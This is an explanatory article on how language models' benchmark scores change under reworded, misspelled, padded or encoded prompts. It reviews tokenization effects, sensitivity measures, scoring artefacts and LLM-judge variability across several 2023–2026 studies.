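# How language models respond to reworded, garbled and encoded prompts

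## What can change in a prompt, and how sensitivity is measured

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text, called a prompt, and produces text in reply. People can write the same task in different words, in a different layout, with many typing errors, or in a cipher. Prompt sensitivity is how much the model's answers depend on the form of the prompt when the task stays the same. To measure it, researchers take questions with known answers, usually from a benchmark (a published set of test questions), make deliberate changes to the prompts, called perturbations, and see which answers change.

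Most benchmark scores come from one wording in one layout. If another, equally reasonable layout would have given a different score, the published score depends on the layout as well as the model. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) found gaps of up to 76 percentage points between equivalent layouts for LLaMA-2-13B, a model from that year. Researchers still dispute how much of this sensitivity remains in newer models and how much of it came from the way answers were scored.

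### From text to tokens

Most models process text as tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. A separate component, the tokenizer, cuts the prompt into these tokens before the model processes it. Each token has an ID number in a fixed list called the vocabulary. The model uses this ID to look up a vector, a row of numbers that represents the token in all later computation.

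Tokenizers usually learn their vocabulary from data. The most common method, byte-pair encoding, starts from single bytes (for English, single characters), merges the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a large body of text into a new token, and repeats. To split new text, the tokenizer applies the same merges in the same order, so a given text always yields the same tokens. Frequent words end up as one token and rare strings as several.

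A small typing error can therefore change the input a lot. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) shows that the tokenizer of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, keeps "doctor" as one token but splits the typo "doctro" into "doct" and "ro". A misplaced space can have a similar effect. The tokenizer of the older model mBERT splits the Turkish phrase "gün sayısı" (day count) into two whole words, but it splits the mistyped "güns ayısı" into four fragments. Many tokenizers also have separate tokens for "hello" with and without a space in front.

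A typo changes both the text and the tokens it is split into, so either could cause the errors that follow. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) separated the two by keeping the text identical and changing only the splits. A vocabulary that contains "cat" also contains "c" and "at", so one can feed the word to the model in pieces that the tokenizer would never choose. With random splits on 20 benchmarks, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct kept 93.4% of its normal performance, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 87.7% and OLMo-2-7B-Instruct 73.1%. With the text split into single characters, the figures were 90.8%, 79.4% and 62.0%. The unusual splits lowered performance, most of all for the weakest of the three models, but did not make the text unreadable to them. In one test, a different split improved results. Grouping the digits of long numbers in threes from the right instead of the left raised Llama's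 accuracy on ten-digit sums from 36.5% to 70.2%.

Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, found the same mixture of tolerance and sensitivity inside a model. During OLMo-2-7B's training, its internal states for a prompt split into tokens in an unusual way moved closer to those for the same prompt split normally. This happened in every layer they plotted except the last, though the states never became identical.

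The choice of tokenizer affects how much accuracy a model loses when a prompt contains errors. Altıntaş and colleagues trained fourteen small models, identical except for their tokenizers, and tested them on simple questions with errors such as misspellings, keyboard slips and odd characters. The most robust model lost 17% of its accuracy on average, and the least robust lost 27%. One model worked byte by byte, so no word could break into unfamiliar pieces, but it still lost 22%. Errors that leave tokens whole can also cause wrong answers. Six of the fourteen models went wrong when "week" became "weak" in a question about the number of days in a week, although both words are ordinary tokens.

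### Five kinds of change

The perturbations in the literature fall roughly into five kinds. The examples all start from the prompt "Question: What is the capital of France?"

| Kind | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | The words and sentence structure | Question: Which city is France's capital? |
| Formatting | Layout, punctuation, capitals, spacing | QUESTION - What is the capital of France? |
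| Noise | Characters or words, by error or deletion | Question: Waht is the captial France? |
| Encoding | The whole text, by a fixed rule | Question: ?ecnarF fo latipac eht si tahW |
| Renaming | The names of symbols or concepts | Question: If "blick" means capital city, what is the blick of France? |

Formatting includes the separator after a field name, the capitals in the name, the spacing between fields and how the options are numbered, all of which Sclar and colleagues varied. It also includes padding. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) put runs of spaces, quotation marks or line breaks before and after the text. They also added material such as a persona or an emotional phrase, which fits none of the five categories exactly and is closest to rewording.

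Obfuscation is a narrower term than perturbation. It means a change that makes the task hard to recognise or read, and it can involve several of the kinds of change in the table. Encoding and renaming usually have this effect. Noise does too if there is enough of it, though a single typo is not enough, and so does wording so indirect that the question is hard to find.

### Whether the information survives

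A sentence written backwards still contains every letter, so anyone who knows the rule can restore it exactly. The same is true of nearly all formatting changes, and of consistent renaming when the prompt includes the key. A model that fails on such a prompt has failed to use information that was in it. The model may still have the skill that the question tests but be unable to decode the prompt. For example, it may fail a geometry question written backwards because it can't reverse the text, even if it can do the geometry.

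Deleting a word, unlike rewording, can change what a prompt says. Without "to", "the price rose to 20 dollars" becomes a different statement. Nobody could reliably answer the original question from it, so a wrong answer is weak evidence against the model. A right answer is more surprising. The model may have guessed, filled the gap from context, or seen the question in its training data (contamination). Typos fall between rewording and deletion. Ordinary prose is redundant enough for readers to correct most of them, but readers can't recover the right number from one with a wrong digit.

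Romanou and colleagues count a perturbation as meaning-preserving if the expected answer stays the same and the question keeps everything a solver needs. They accept that a model may tokenize the two versions "completely differently" even though a human finds them equivalent. They checked the four riskiest types of change in their collection (typos, merged words, split words and deleted function words). GPT-5 compared 2,400 changed questions with their originals and judged that five had lost something crucial. On a smaller sample, three human annotators agreed with GPT-5 94% of the time. The failures were predictable, such as a broken "greater than" or a missing "of" or "to" between two quantities. This is good evidence for their own settings, which also kept typos out of equations, but heavier garbling needs a separate check.

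### The measures on a small table

Suppose a model answers five questions, each in four versions. In the table, 1 means a correct answer and 0 means a wrong one.

| Question | Original | Typos | Paraphrase | Padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Accuracy** | **0.6** | **0.4** | **0.8** | **0.4** |

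The **accuracy drop** is the accuracy on the original prompts minus the accuracy on the changed ones. Typos and padding each lower accuracy by 0.2 here, or 20 percentage points. The paraphrase has a negative drop, meaning that accuracy rose. When there are several changes, Romanou and colleagues report the largest drop, which is again 0.2. Altıntaş and colleagues divide the drop by the original accuracy, so the same 0.2 becomes a drop of one third. Comparing papers therefore requires checking which kind of drop each one reports.

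The **range** is the gap between the best and worst versions, here 0.8 minus 0.4, or 0.4. It is twice the drop because the original was not the best version. Adding versions can widen the range but cannot narrow it. Sclar and colleagues call the range the "spread". They sampled ten layouts for each task, so they treat their figures as lower bounds.

Both of these measures compare column averages, which can hide changes on individual questions. Accuracy is the same with typos as with padding, but typos make the model miss question 2 and padding makes it miss question 3. **Consistency** is measured across the rows, by counting the questions that have the same result in every version. Here that is two of the five, questions 1 and 5. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) calls this measure "perfect agreement" and applies it to questions whose answers are all right or all wrong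 under the paper's twelve prompt templates. A template is the fixed wording and layout that surrounds each question.

This is consistency of correctness, and consistency of the answer itself is a stricter standard. The zeros for question 5 could stand for the same wrong option four times or for four different ones. If the wrong answers differ, the model gives the same answer every time to only one question in five. The stricter measure has the advantage of needing no answer key, which *What Did I Do Wrong?* (2024) also notes about its own measure of how far predictions shift between prompts. It can also show whether wrong answers match. *From Form(s) to Meaning* (2024) compares answers to the same question in different languages, and argues that a shared mistake is better evidence of a common underlying representation than a shared correct answer. A model could have learned the right answer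 separately in each language, but the same error is unlikely to occur in both sets of training text.

**Worst-case accuracy** is the share of questions that the model gets right in every version. Only question 1 meets this condition, so worst-case accuracy in the table is 0.2. *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (Cao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) uses a more general form, which takes the lowest score over all paraphrases of each question and averages these scores over the questions. Worst-case accuracy is easy to confuse with the accuracy of the worst version, which is 0.4 in the table. The two are equal only when the same version has the lowest score on every question.

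That rarely happens in practice. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, proves that the range of the column averages cannot exceed the average gap within rows. In the table, three of the five questions have both a right and a wrong answer, so the average gap is 0.6, while the range is 0.4. Across four models, Sadrieh attributes an average of 54% of the variability within questions to particular combinations of phrasing and question, which ranking the phrasings from good to bad would not capture. Sadrieh also objects to counting question 5 as stable, because a model that fails everything would then look perfectly robust. Without question 5, which the model never solves, one of the remaining four questions is stable. Researchers can also use the same grid of ones and zeros to split the variation into a part that comes from the questions and a part that comes from the prompts.

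With any of these measures, randomness in a model's output can look like sensitivity to the prompt. Many models pick each token partly at random, so the same prompt may get a right answer once and a wrong one the next time. Worst-case accuracy is affected most. On a large set of two-option questions, each worded four ways, a model that guessed at random would score about 0.5 on every version, with almost no range, but would get all four versions right for only about one question in sixteen. Hua and colleagues avoid the problem by always taking the most probable token. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt once, and acknowledge that their estimate of prompt-related variation is an upper bound where the model's output is random.

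**Rank correlation** needs more than one model. Call the model in the table A, and suppose that models B, C and D score 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 on the original prompts. A, with 0.6, is second. On the paraphrases A rises to 0.8, B falls to 0.6 and the other two stay put, so A and B change places. Spearman's formula, which Hua and colleagues use, is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (K(K² − 1)),

where K is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Here d is 1 for A, 1 for B and 0 for the others, which gives 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. A value of 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse order. With so few models the scale is coarse: one swap of neighbours costs 0.2 among four models and less than 0.06 among six.

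### What a wrong answer can mean

These numbers are of little use unless we know that the changed prompt still poses the same task. *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues, 2025) used language models to write nine variations on each of 11,469 trivia questions. One original question asks in which city the Blue and White Niles meet, and a variation asks at which "geographical location" they meet. The answer "Sudan's confluence" was marked wrong because the answer key has Khartoum, but the variation no longer asks for a city, and a confluence is a location. Another variation asks for the name of the actor who played Newman in *Seinfeld*. The model's answer, "Jerry Seinfeld co-star", is wrong even for the reworded question because it doesn't give a name.

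Scoring can exaggerate a model's sensitivity even when a new prompt leaves the task unchanged. A program that looks for an exact string rejects correct answers that are worded differently, so if a new template changes how the model phrases its answers, the score can fall even though the answers are still correct. Hua and colleagues argue that much of the reported sensitivity arose this way. An LLM judge, a language model used to check whether an answer means the same as the reference answer, avoids this problem, but the result then depends on the judge.

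It is harder to tell whether the model worked from the text of the task or recognised a familiar one. A model trained on a question may need only a few of its words to produce the answer, and will then look robust to typos and paraphrases because of recall. Renaming and encoding remove the familiar words but keep the logic, so a fall in accuracy may mean that the model had relied on recall, or equally that the decoding was too hard. Deleting the question provides another test, since a model that still answers correctly must have got the answer from something other than the question.

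## Reworded prompts and the way answers are scored

The 76-point gap in LLaMA-2-13B came from changes that most readers would hardly notice. Sclar and colleagues gave each model an instruction, one or five worked examples and a new question. They kept the examples and their order fixed and varied only layout details such as separators and capitals. In all 53 tasks, the model had to choose from a fixed set of answers.

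Most gaps were much smaller than 76 points. The median was 7.5 points, though a fifth of the tasks had a gap of at least 15 points in every LLaMA-2 setting. The effect persisted with larger models, more worked examples and instruction tuning (extra training in following instructions). For GPT-3.5, with 320 layouts, the median gap was 6.4 points and the largest was 56. No single layout was best for all models. When one layout beat another on one model, it did so on a second model only 56% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

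In one task reported by Sclar and colleagues, the model had to sort short passages into four types of stereotype. Accuracy was 4.3% with colons after the field names "passage" and "answer", and 82.6% without them. Blind guessing would give about 25%, so with the colons the model must have favoured wrong labels systematically. Under a different scoring rule, however, the version with colons did better, at 61.2% against 33.2%.

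### How a scoring rule can miss a correct answer

The figures of 4.3% and 82.6% come from log-likelihood scoring, also called probability ranking. The model never writes an answer. Instead, a program attaches each permitted answer to the prompt in turn and reads off the probability that the model gives to that continuation. For an answer o made of the tokens o₁ to oₙ, the score is

log P(o | prompt) = Σᵢ log P(oᵢ | prompt, o₁, …, oᵢ₋₁),

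and the answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice.

This works if the model is about to name an option when the prompt ends. One of the templates that Hua and colleagues used specifies a reply in the form "I have chosen option [choice]". Suppose the right option is B. The model might give "I" a probability of 0.98 as the next token, "A" 0.004 and "B" 0.002. If the program compares only the letters, it records A, even though the model would have written "I have chosen option B" if left to write freely.

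Rigid answer matching applies a fixed rule to the text the model writes. The figures of 61.2% and 33.2% come from a rule that checks whether the reply begins with the expected answer. The reply "The type is gender" would fail this check even if the right answer is "gender". Under this rule, the median range rose from 7.5 points to between 12 and 28, depending on the model. Much of the loss in accuracy came from replies that did not begin with any valid option. For Falcon-7B-Instruct, the correlation between accuracy and the share of replies that matched some option, right or wrong, was about 0.96. Some of the unmatched replies may have been nonsense and others correct answers in different words, but the rule marks both as wrong.

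Scoring by word overlap is more lenient but has a similar weakness. For NarrativeQA, a benchmark of questions about stories and film scripts, Hua and colleagues used the usual F1 score. F1 combines the share of the model's words that appear in the reference answer with the share of the reference's words that appear in the model's answer. If the reference is "50 years" and the model writes "Fifty years", both shares are one half, so F1 is 0.5. A template that leads the model to spell out numbers would halve the model's score on this question, although the answer is right.

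### The same templates with an LLM judge

To find out how much of the reported sensitivity came from such rules, Hua and colleagues scored answers both with the usual rules and with an LLM judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash. They tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025. Four were open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (LLaMA-3.1, Qwen-2, Gemma-2 and Ministral), and three were commercial (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). GPT-4o paraphrased the original prompts to produce twelve templates. The multiple-choice templates varied the instruction, the option labels and the requested reply format, but kept the question and the options the same.

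On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy under log-likelihood scoring ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across the prompt templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When the judge scored the answers, mean accuracy was 0.90 and the standard deviation was 0.005.

The log-likelihood figures seem to reflect a failure of scoring. Guessing among four options would give an accuracy of 0.25, and the average accuracy under the judge was 0.90. Twelve scores spaced evenly between those two values would have a standard deviation of only about 0.20, whereas three scores of 0.25 and nine of 0.90 would give 0.28. Other mixtures also fit the reported figures, but the scores must have clustered towards the two ends. On some templates, log-likelihood scoring therefore probably captured almost none of Gemma-2's knowledge.

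The paper gives Gemma-2's judge-scored range as 0.17, which cannot be right if the standard deviation is 0.005, as reported. Twelve values with range R have a standard deviation of at least R/√24, the minimum occurring when one value lies at each end and the other ten lie exactly in the middle. For a range of 0.17, that minimum is 0.035, seven times the reported figure. A range of 0.017 would fit, so the decimal point is probably misplaced. The comparison holds either way, because even 0.17 is far below 0.65.

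The models' ranking also became steadier. The table gives the average rank correlation between pairs of templates. Its last column comes from a separate check by human markers.

| Benchmark | Usual scoring | LLM judge, same models | LLM judge, all seven models | Questions with the same correctness in all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 | 80% |
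| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | – | 66% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
| SimpleQA | – | – | 0.81 | 88% |

For the three multiple-choice benchmarks at the top, the usual scoring covers only the four open-weight models. The NarrativeQA comparison covers only LLaMA-3.1 and the commercial models because the benchmark's texts are long. The paper's text gives 0.40, not 0.59, for NarrativeQA under the usual scoring.

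Automatic rules can also work well, as they did on MATH, a set of competition problems. The scoring program extracts the final expression, simplifies it and checks whether it is mathematically equivalent to the reference, so 1/2 and 0.5 would count as the same answer. Rankings were as steady with these rules as with the judge. However, the MATH templates were a mild test, since most differed only in the worked examples and in short labels such as "Problem" and "Solution".

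Newer models do not explain the difference from 2023. Hua and colleagues also tested Llama-2-7B-Chat, from the same family as the model with the 76-point gap. With the judge scoring answers, its standard deviation fell from 0.14 to 0.018 and its mean accuracy rose from 0.37 to 0.56. But they used their own templates, so we can't tell how much of the original gap a judge would have removed.

### What the averages hide

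For the human check, three students marked replies to 50 questions from each benchmark under all twelve templates, 3,600 replies in total. The replies for each benchmark came from one model, either Gemma-2 or GPT-4.1-mini. For 73% of the questions, the model was either right under every template or wrong under every template. Hua and colleagues take this as strong evidence that templates matter little. But on the other 27%, the model was right under some templates and wrong under others, even with people doing the marking. This was true of 24 of the 50 questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

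The small standard deviations are compatible with this because gains and losses on single questions cancel out. The 73% also includes questions that the model got wrong every time, which Sadrieh would not count as evidence of stability. So the judge-scored results support a claim about average accuracy much better than a claim about individual answers, which matter more to someone asking a model one hard question.

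Rankings of similar models also remain uncertain on hard questions. On GPQA Diamond, the judge only raised the correlation for the four open-weight models from 0.15 to 0.50. The correlation for all seven models was higher, at 0.90, probably because the commercial models are stronger and small shifts in score cannot reverse a large gap between models.

The changes were mild. All twelve templates were fluent, and none altered the question or contained typos or padding, both of which also lower scores. The paper's title raises the question of whether prompt sensitivity is a flaw or an artefact, but its experiment covers only changes to the wording and layout around an intact question.

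Other results from late 2025 suggest more sensitivity, but some have the same scoring problem. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character between worked examples, choosing from 30 options such as "#", "&" and a line break. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, varied by 18 to 29 points for three open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and by 16 points for Llama-3.1-70B. GPT-4o scored 79% with "@" and 33% with "?". The team scored the open-weight models by log-likelihood. For GPT-4o, they used a text-matching pattern, after finding that the standard one did not extract its answers correctly. Using a judge to score the answers might have shown much less variation.

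Some of Su and colleagues' other evidence is harder to attribute to scoring. When Llama-3.1-8B had to look up an entry in a list, its accuracy ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the separator. They also found that the model's attention gave the relevant entry 25% more weight when line breaks rather than spaces separated the examples. This suggests that some separators make the prompt harder for the model to use. But after ordinary fine-tuning, the MMLU score of a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, varied by only about one point across the same 30 characters.

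*ReliableEval* (2025) also reports substantial prompt sensitivity in two leading models of the time, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It proposes sampling many versions of each prompt and estimating how many are needed for a reliable result.

### When the judge's own instructions change

An LLM judge also works from a prompt, so replacing a matching rule with a judge could move some of the sensitivity from the model's answers to the marking. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) raise this point in *JudgeSense* against the argument that sensitivity is an artefact. They tested 25 judges on 880 items, each with two versions of the instructions. One asks whether a statement is "factually correct" and the other whether it is "accurate", and both ask for a yes or no.

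Judges also change their verdicts when nothing in the prompt has changed, so the team repeated each prompt and calculated

cost of rewording = agreement between repeats − agreement between wordings.

Claude Haiku, for example, gave the same coherence rating to 99.8% of summaries when the prompt was repeated, but to only 79.2% when the wording changed, a drop of 20.6 percentage points. Measuring the drop can make an inconsistent judge look stable. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave the same coherence rating on only 67% of repeats, so its agreement had less room to fall, and it dropped only 5.4 points. Bellibatlu and colleagues excluded results with less than 90% agreement between repeats from their averages.

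The average drop was 18.1 points for rating the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, 5.7 for judging facts, 4.5 for choosing the response people preferred, and 3.4 for choosing the more relevant passage. After allowing for the fact that judges from the same company tend to behave alike, only the drops for coherence and facts were clearly above two points, the smallest effect the team had considered of practical interest. The five-point scale accounts for much of the coherence result, since merging the ratings into "high" and "low" reduced the drop to 7.4 points. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) likewise finds that the rating scale explains 40.3% of the numerical sensitivity in model-given scores, while the prompting strategy explains less than 0.1%.

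The *JudgeSense* results cover no OpenAI models, and nobody independently checked that the instructions in each pair call for the same judgement. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, tested two OpenAI judges on ten questions with two prompts meant to be equivalent. In 5 of the 20 cases, changing the prompt changed the judge's most common verdict over 20 trials. The test was small, and it was demanding because the competing responses were deliberately close in quality and one prompt added step-by-step instructions.

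Averages can hide changes in a judge's verdicts as well as in a model's answers. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare two models' responses to 500 prompts from a benchmark called Arena-Hard. Rerunning the same instructions moved the overall score by about one point but changed the outcome (a win for either model, or a tie) on 21.2% of prompts. Instructions that put accuracy first moved the score by only half a point but changed 26.9% of outcomes, which was 6.7 percentage points more than the average for rerunning each set of instructions unchanged. The accuracy-first instructions altered the criteria as well as the wording, so paraphrase alone does not explain the extra changes. Most of the instability was in close contests. A rerun changed 43.4% of outcomes where the judge had rated the responses equal, but only about 5% where it had strongly preferred one.

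None of these experiments tested the exact task that Hua and colleagues gave their judge, which was to check a reply against a known answer. That is usually easier than rating coherence or choosing between two good responses. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, their judge agreed almost perfectly with the human markers (Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was at least 0.97). On NarrativeQA, where answers can take many forms, the kappa was 0.67, close to the agreement among the markers themselves.

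The choice of judge still affected one of their results. On ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation across templates was 0.020 when Gemini 2.0 Flash judged its own replies and 0.005 when GPT-4o-mini judged them. An error of this size could not explain Gemma-2's fall from 0.90 to 0.25 under log-likelihood scoring, but it matters when the remaining differences between templates are only a point or two.

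## Typos, spacing and paraphrases in standard benchmarks

The templates that Hua and colleagues compared all left the question intact. Brittlebench (March 2026, revised in October) changed the questions too. Romanou and colleagues, most of them at Meta, added typing errors, odd spacing and extra text to existing benchmarks, and used GPT-4o to write paraphrases.

The study's eight main models included two commercial models from 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. The other six were open-weight: Qwen3 with 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion, and Llama 3.3 with 70 billion. Six of the eight benchmarks are multiple-choice: MMLU, ARC, GPQA, TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MathQA (word problems) and LogiQA (logical reasoning). The other two, GSM8K (school maths problems) and HumanEval (short programming tasks), need a written answer and have results for only two of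 the models.

The fifteen changes fall into four groups:

- Word-level changes are typos, deleted function words such as "the" and "of", merged words, split words, extra spaces around punctuation, and runs of spaces at random points in the text.
- Padding puts five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the prompt.
- Augmentation adds a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase.
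- Paraphrasing replaces words, rearranges the syntax or rewrites the question freely.

Some of the noise was heavy. The program selected each word for typos with a probability of one half. To add runs of spaces, it inserted one to ten spaces after each character with a probability of 10%, enough to break up many of the longer words. GPT-5 checked whether changed questions still contained everything a solver needed, and 99.8% passed. This check did not cover the runs of spaces or the maths and programming tasks. Three people rated the paraphrases separately, and about 98% of their ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5.

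### What each kind of change cost

The table shows each model's accuracy on the original multiple-choice questions and the drop, in percentage points, for each group of changes. All figures are averages over the six benchmarks, and the prompts contained no worked examples.

| Model | Original accuracy (%) | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
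| GPT-5 | 74.0 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5 | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.5 | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.7 | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.4 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 64.7 | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.5 | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Each drop is for the most harmful change in its group. The word-level group has six changes and the others have three each, so it had more chances to include a very harmful one. Averaged over all six word-level changes, the drop was 2.5 to 5.8 points, depending on the model. Typos were the most harmful change for six of the eight models, and runs of spaces were for the other two, Claude Opus 4.5 and Llama-3.1-8B. Deleting function words lowered scores by 4.6 to 8.3 points. Merged words and extra spaces around punctuation did little harm to any model except GPT-5.

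Larger models were only slightly more robust to typos, which lowered Qwen3's score by 9.3 points at 4 billion parameters and by 7.5 at 32 billion. *LANTERN* (2026), a test of noisy prompts on small open-weight models, likewise found no clear link between size and robustness. The drops also varied widely between benchmarks. When Romanou and colleagues resampled the six benchmarks, the 95% interval for the word-level drop ran from 4.2 to 10.1 points for Claude and from 4.1 to 17.2 for GPT-5, so the table doesn't establish which model is more robust.

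Typos and deletions lowered GPT-5's score by 8 to 9 points. Each of the other ten changes outside the padding group lowered it by 3.5 to 5.7 points, even paraphrases and spaces around punctuation, which hardly affected most other models. These ten losses are so similar that they may share a cause in how the model replied or how the program read its replies, though Romanou and colleagues do not investigate this. They ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, a common setting in evaluations because it is cheap, and they treat its scores as a lower bound.

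Paraphrases lowered the other seven models' accuracy by about a point or less and raised the average accuracy of the two Llama 3.1 models by roughly 2 to 3 points. This agrees with the small effects that Hua and colleagues found for reworded templates. However, Romanou and colleagues warn that GPT-4o may have made the questions easier by putting them into more standard language. Paraphrases written by people might lower accuracy more.

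### Where the figure of 21% comes from

Romanou and colleagues report in their summary that average performance fell by up to about 21%, but they don't identify the result behind this figure. The closest match among the main results is Llama-3.1-8B with quotation marks around the prompt, where accuracy fell from 43.5% to 21.9%, a drop of 21.6 points, or about half. Llama-3.3-70B's average drop on HumanEval, 21.3 points, is another near match. When the prompt included worked examples, adding quotation marks lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 27.3 points, a larger drop than either.

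An accuracy of 21.9% is about what blind guessing would give on questions with four or five options. With worked examples, the same padding lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy to 10.7%, far below guessing. The models had to put their letter inside a tag for a program to extract, and many of Llama's replies probably had no letter there. If so, the headline figure partly measures failure to follow the reply format, which is a real weakness but a different one from failing to answer the question.

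Similar doubts apply to GSM8K, where padding lowered Qwen3-32B's score from 65.1% to 20.5%. In Brittlebench, Llama-3.3-70B solved only 53.8% of the unchanged problems, but Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, found 92% to 95% for the same model on samples of 100 GSM8K problems. Something in the Brittlebench set-up must have caused many correct solutions to be marked wrong before any perturbation, and padding could have increased that number. Adding a persona or other text raised Llama's score by 11.8 points, which would fit this explanation if the added text changed how the model laid out its answers.

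On HumanEval, word-level changes reduced Qwen3-32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9% and Llama-3.3-70B's from 47.6% to 1.8%. Romanou and colleagues examined these failures and found that the models had copied broken words from the prompt into their programs, writing "numbe r" where the code needed "number". The logic was often right, but the spaces inside names kept the programs from running.

### Rankings and combined changes

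Romanou and colleagues ranked the six open-weight models on each benchmark before and after each change. A single change altered the order in 63% of cases. With no worked examples, the average rank correlation with the original order was lowest for padding with line breaks (0.63) and quotation marks (0.67), and highest for spaces around punctuation (0.91). For typos it was 0.82, about the same as if first swapped with second, third with fourth and fifth with sixth. Rankings changed less when the prompt included worked examples.

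Typos lowered accuracy more than line breaks did, but they changed the models' ranking less because accuracy fell by similar amounts for all six. Line breaks lowered accuracy by 8.1 points for Llama-3.1-70B and by no more than 3.3 for any other model.

The 63% counts any change of order, even between models that were almost tied. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of German public-sector tasks, some of the 15 models moved by up to seven places when the prompt changed, but the median model's overall score varied by only 0.034, compared with a gap of 0.242 across the models. The top and bottom groups stayed apart, and most of the movement was in the middle, where scores were close.

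Real prompts often have several faults at once. Romanou and colleagues tested pairs of changes, using only Qwen3-8B on MMLU, and accuracy dropped by up to about 45%, far more than from either change alone. The order of the changes affected the result, and the second change rarely cancelled the harm of the first. They also tested Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B with increasing numbers of a single kind of fault. Accuracy fell fairly steadily as typos accumulated and more sharply with many quotation marks, while extra spaces and line breaks had small, irregular effects.

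### Whether reasoning helps

A model that works through a problem in writing might notice a typo and correct it. Romanou and colleagues tested this on Claude Opus 4.5 with typos, deleted function words and runs of spaces. The changes lowered its accuracy from 92.00% to 89.21% without written reasoning, and from 93.02% to 90.64% with it. The drop was about 15% smaller with reasoning, at 2.38 points instead of 2.79.

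Both drops are much smaller than in the main results, where the same three changes lowered Claude's scores by 5.1 points on average. The reasoning test pooled all the questions instead of averaging the benchmarks, which gives large benchmarks such as MMLU more weight. It also left out every question for which the program could not extract an answer. If the noise made answers harder to extract from Claude's replies, part of the loss in the main results would not show up here.

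GPT-5 also rated Claude's reasoning from 0 to 100. The changes lowered the average rating by about two points, and correct answers tended to have higher-rated reasoning. Romanou and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps mainly when the noise has not damaged it. But GPT-5's instructions included the correct answer, so it may have rated some reasoning higher because that reasoning led to the right result.

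An August 2026 test of newer models was less encouraging. Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on 100 questions from each of four benchmarks: GSM8K, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), PIQA (everyday physics) and HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues). They ran the model with its built-in reasoning off and then set to high, and put one wrong character into a tenth of the words.

| Average accuracy of GPT-5.4 (%) | Original | Neighbouring key | Adjacent letters swapped |
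|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 90.8 | 81.5 | 85.8 |
| Reasoning on high | 90.5 | 75.8 | 81.8 |

Neighbouring-key errors lowered scores by 9.3 points without reasoning and 14.7 with it. Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning amplifies the damage, but the evidence is weak because the difference comes from 400 questions and its direction varies by benchmark. Reasoning increased the drop on HellaSwag from 6 points to 23, but halved it on PIQA from 16 to 8. The test is better evidence that reasoning didn't stop typos from lowering scores.

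Some of these typos also changed the task. Swapping two digits turns 48 into 84, so a model that correctly solves the altered problem is marked wrong. Brittlebench avoided this by keeping typos out of equations. Typos in ordinary words also caused errors. Among GSM8K problems that four open-weight models had originally solved, character swaps led to a wrong answer in 77% of cases when they affected a number and in 33% when they did not.

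The size of the effect is uncertain even for one model. In three of Zhu and colleagues' experiments, neighbouring-key errors in a tenth of the words lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on GSM8K by 18, 5 and 38 points. The experiments used different question samples and prompt templates.

Changes that break words into more fragments sometimes cause fewer errors. On GSM8K, swapping letters lowered Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 95% to 79%. Replacing characters with similar-looking ones, as scanning software sometimes does, broke words into more fragments but lowered accuracy only to 91%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this is because models have seen such fragments in training.

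Correcting the prompt first was unreliable. For Llama-3.1-8B, a spell-checker recovered 30% of the accuracy lost to neighbouring-key errors on BoolQ, but it lowered accuracy further for swapped letters because it sometimes chose the wrong word. Asking the model to repair the text reduced BoolQ accuracy from 73% to 13% because the model rewrote parts of the passage that the question depended on.

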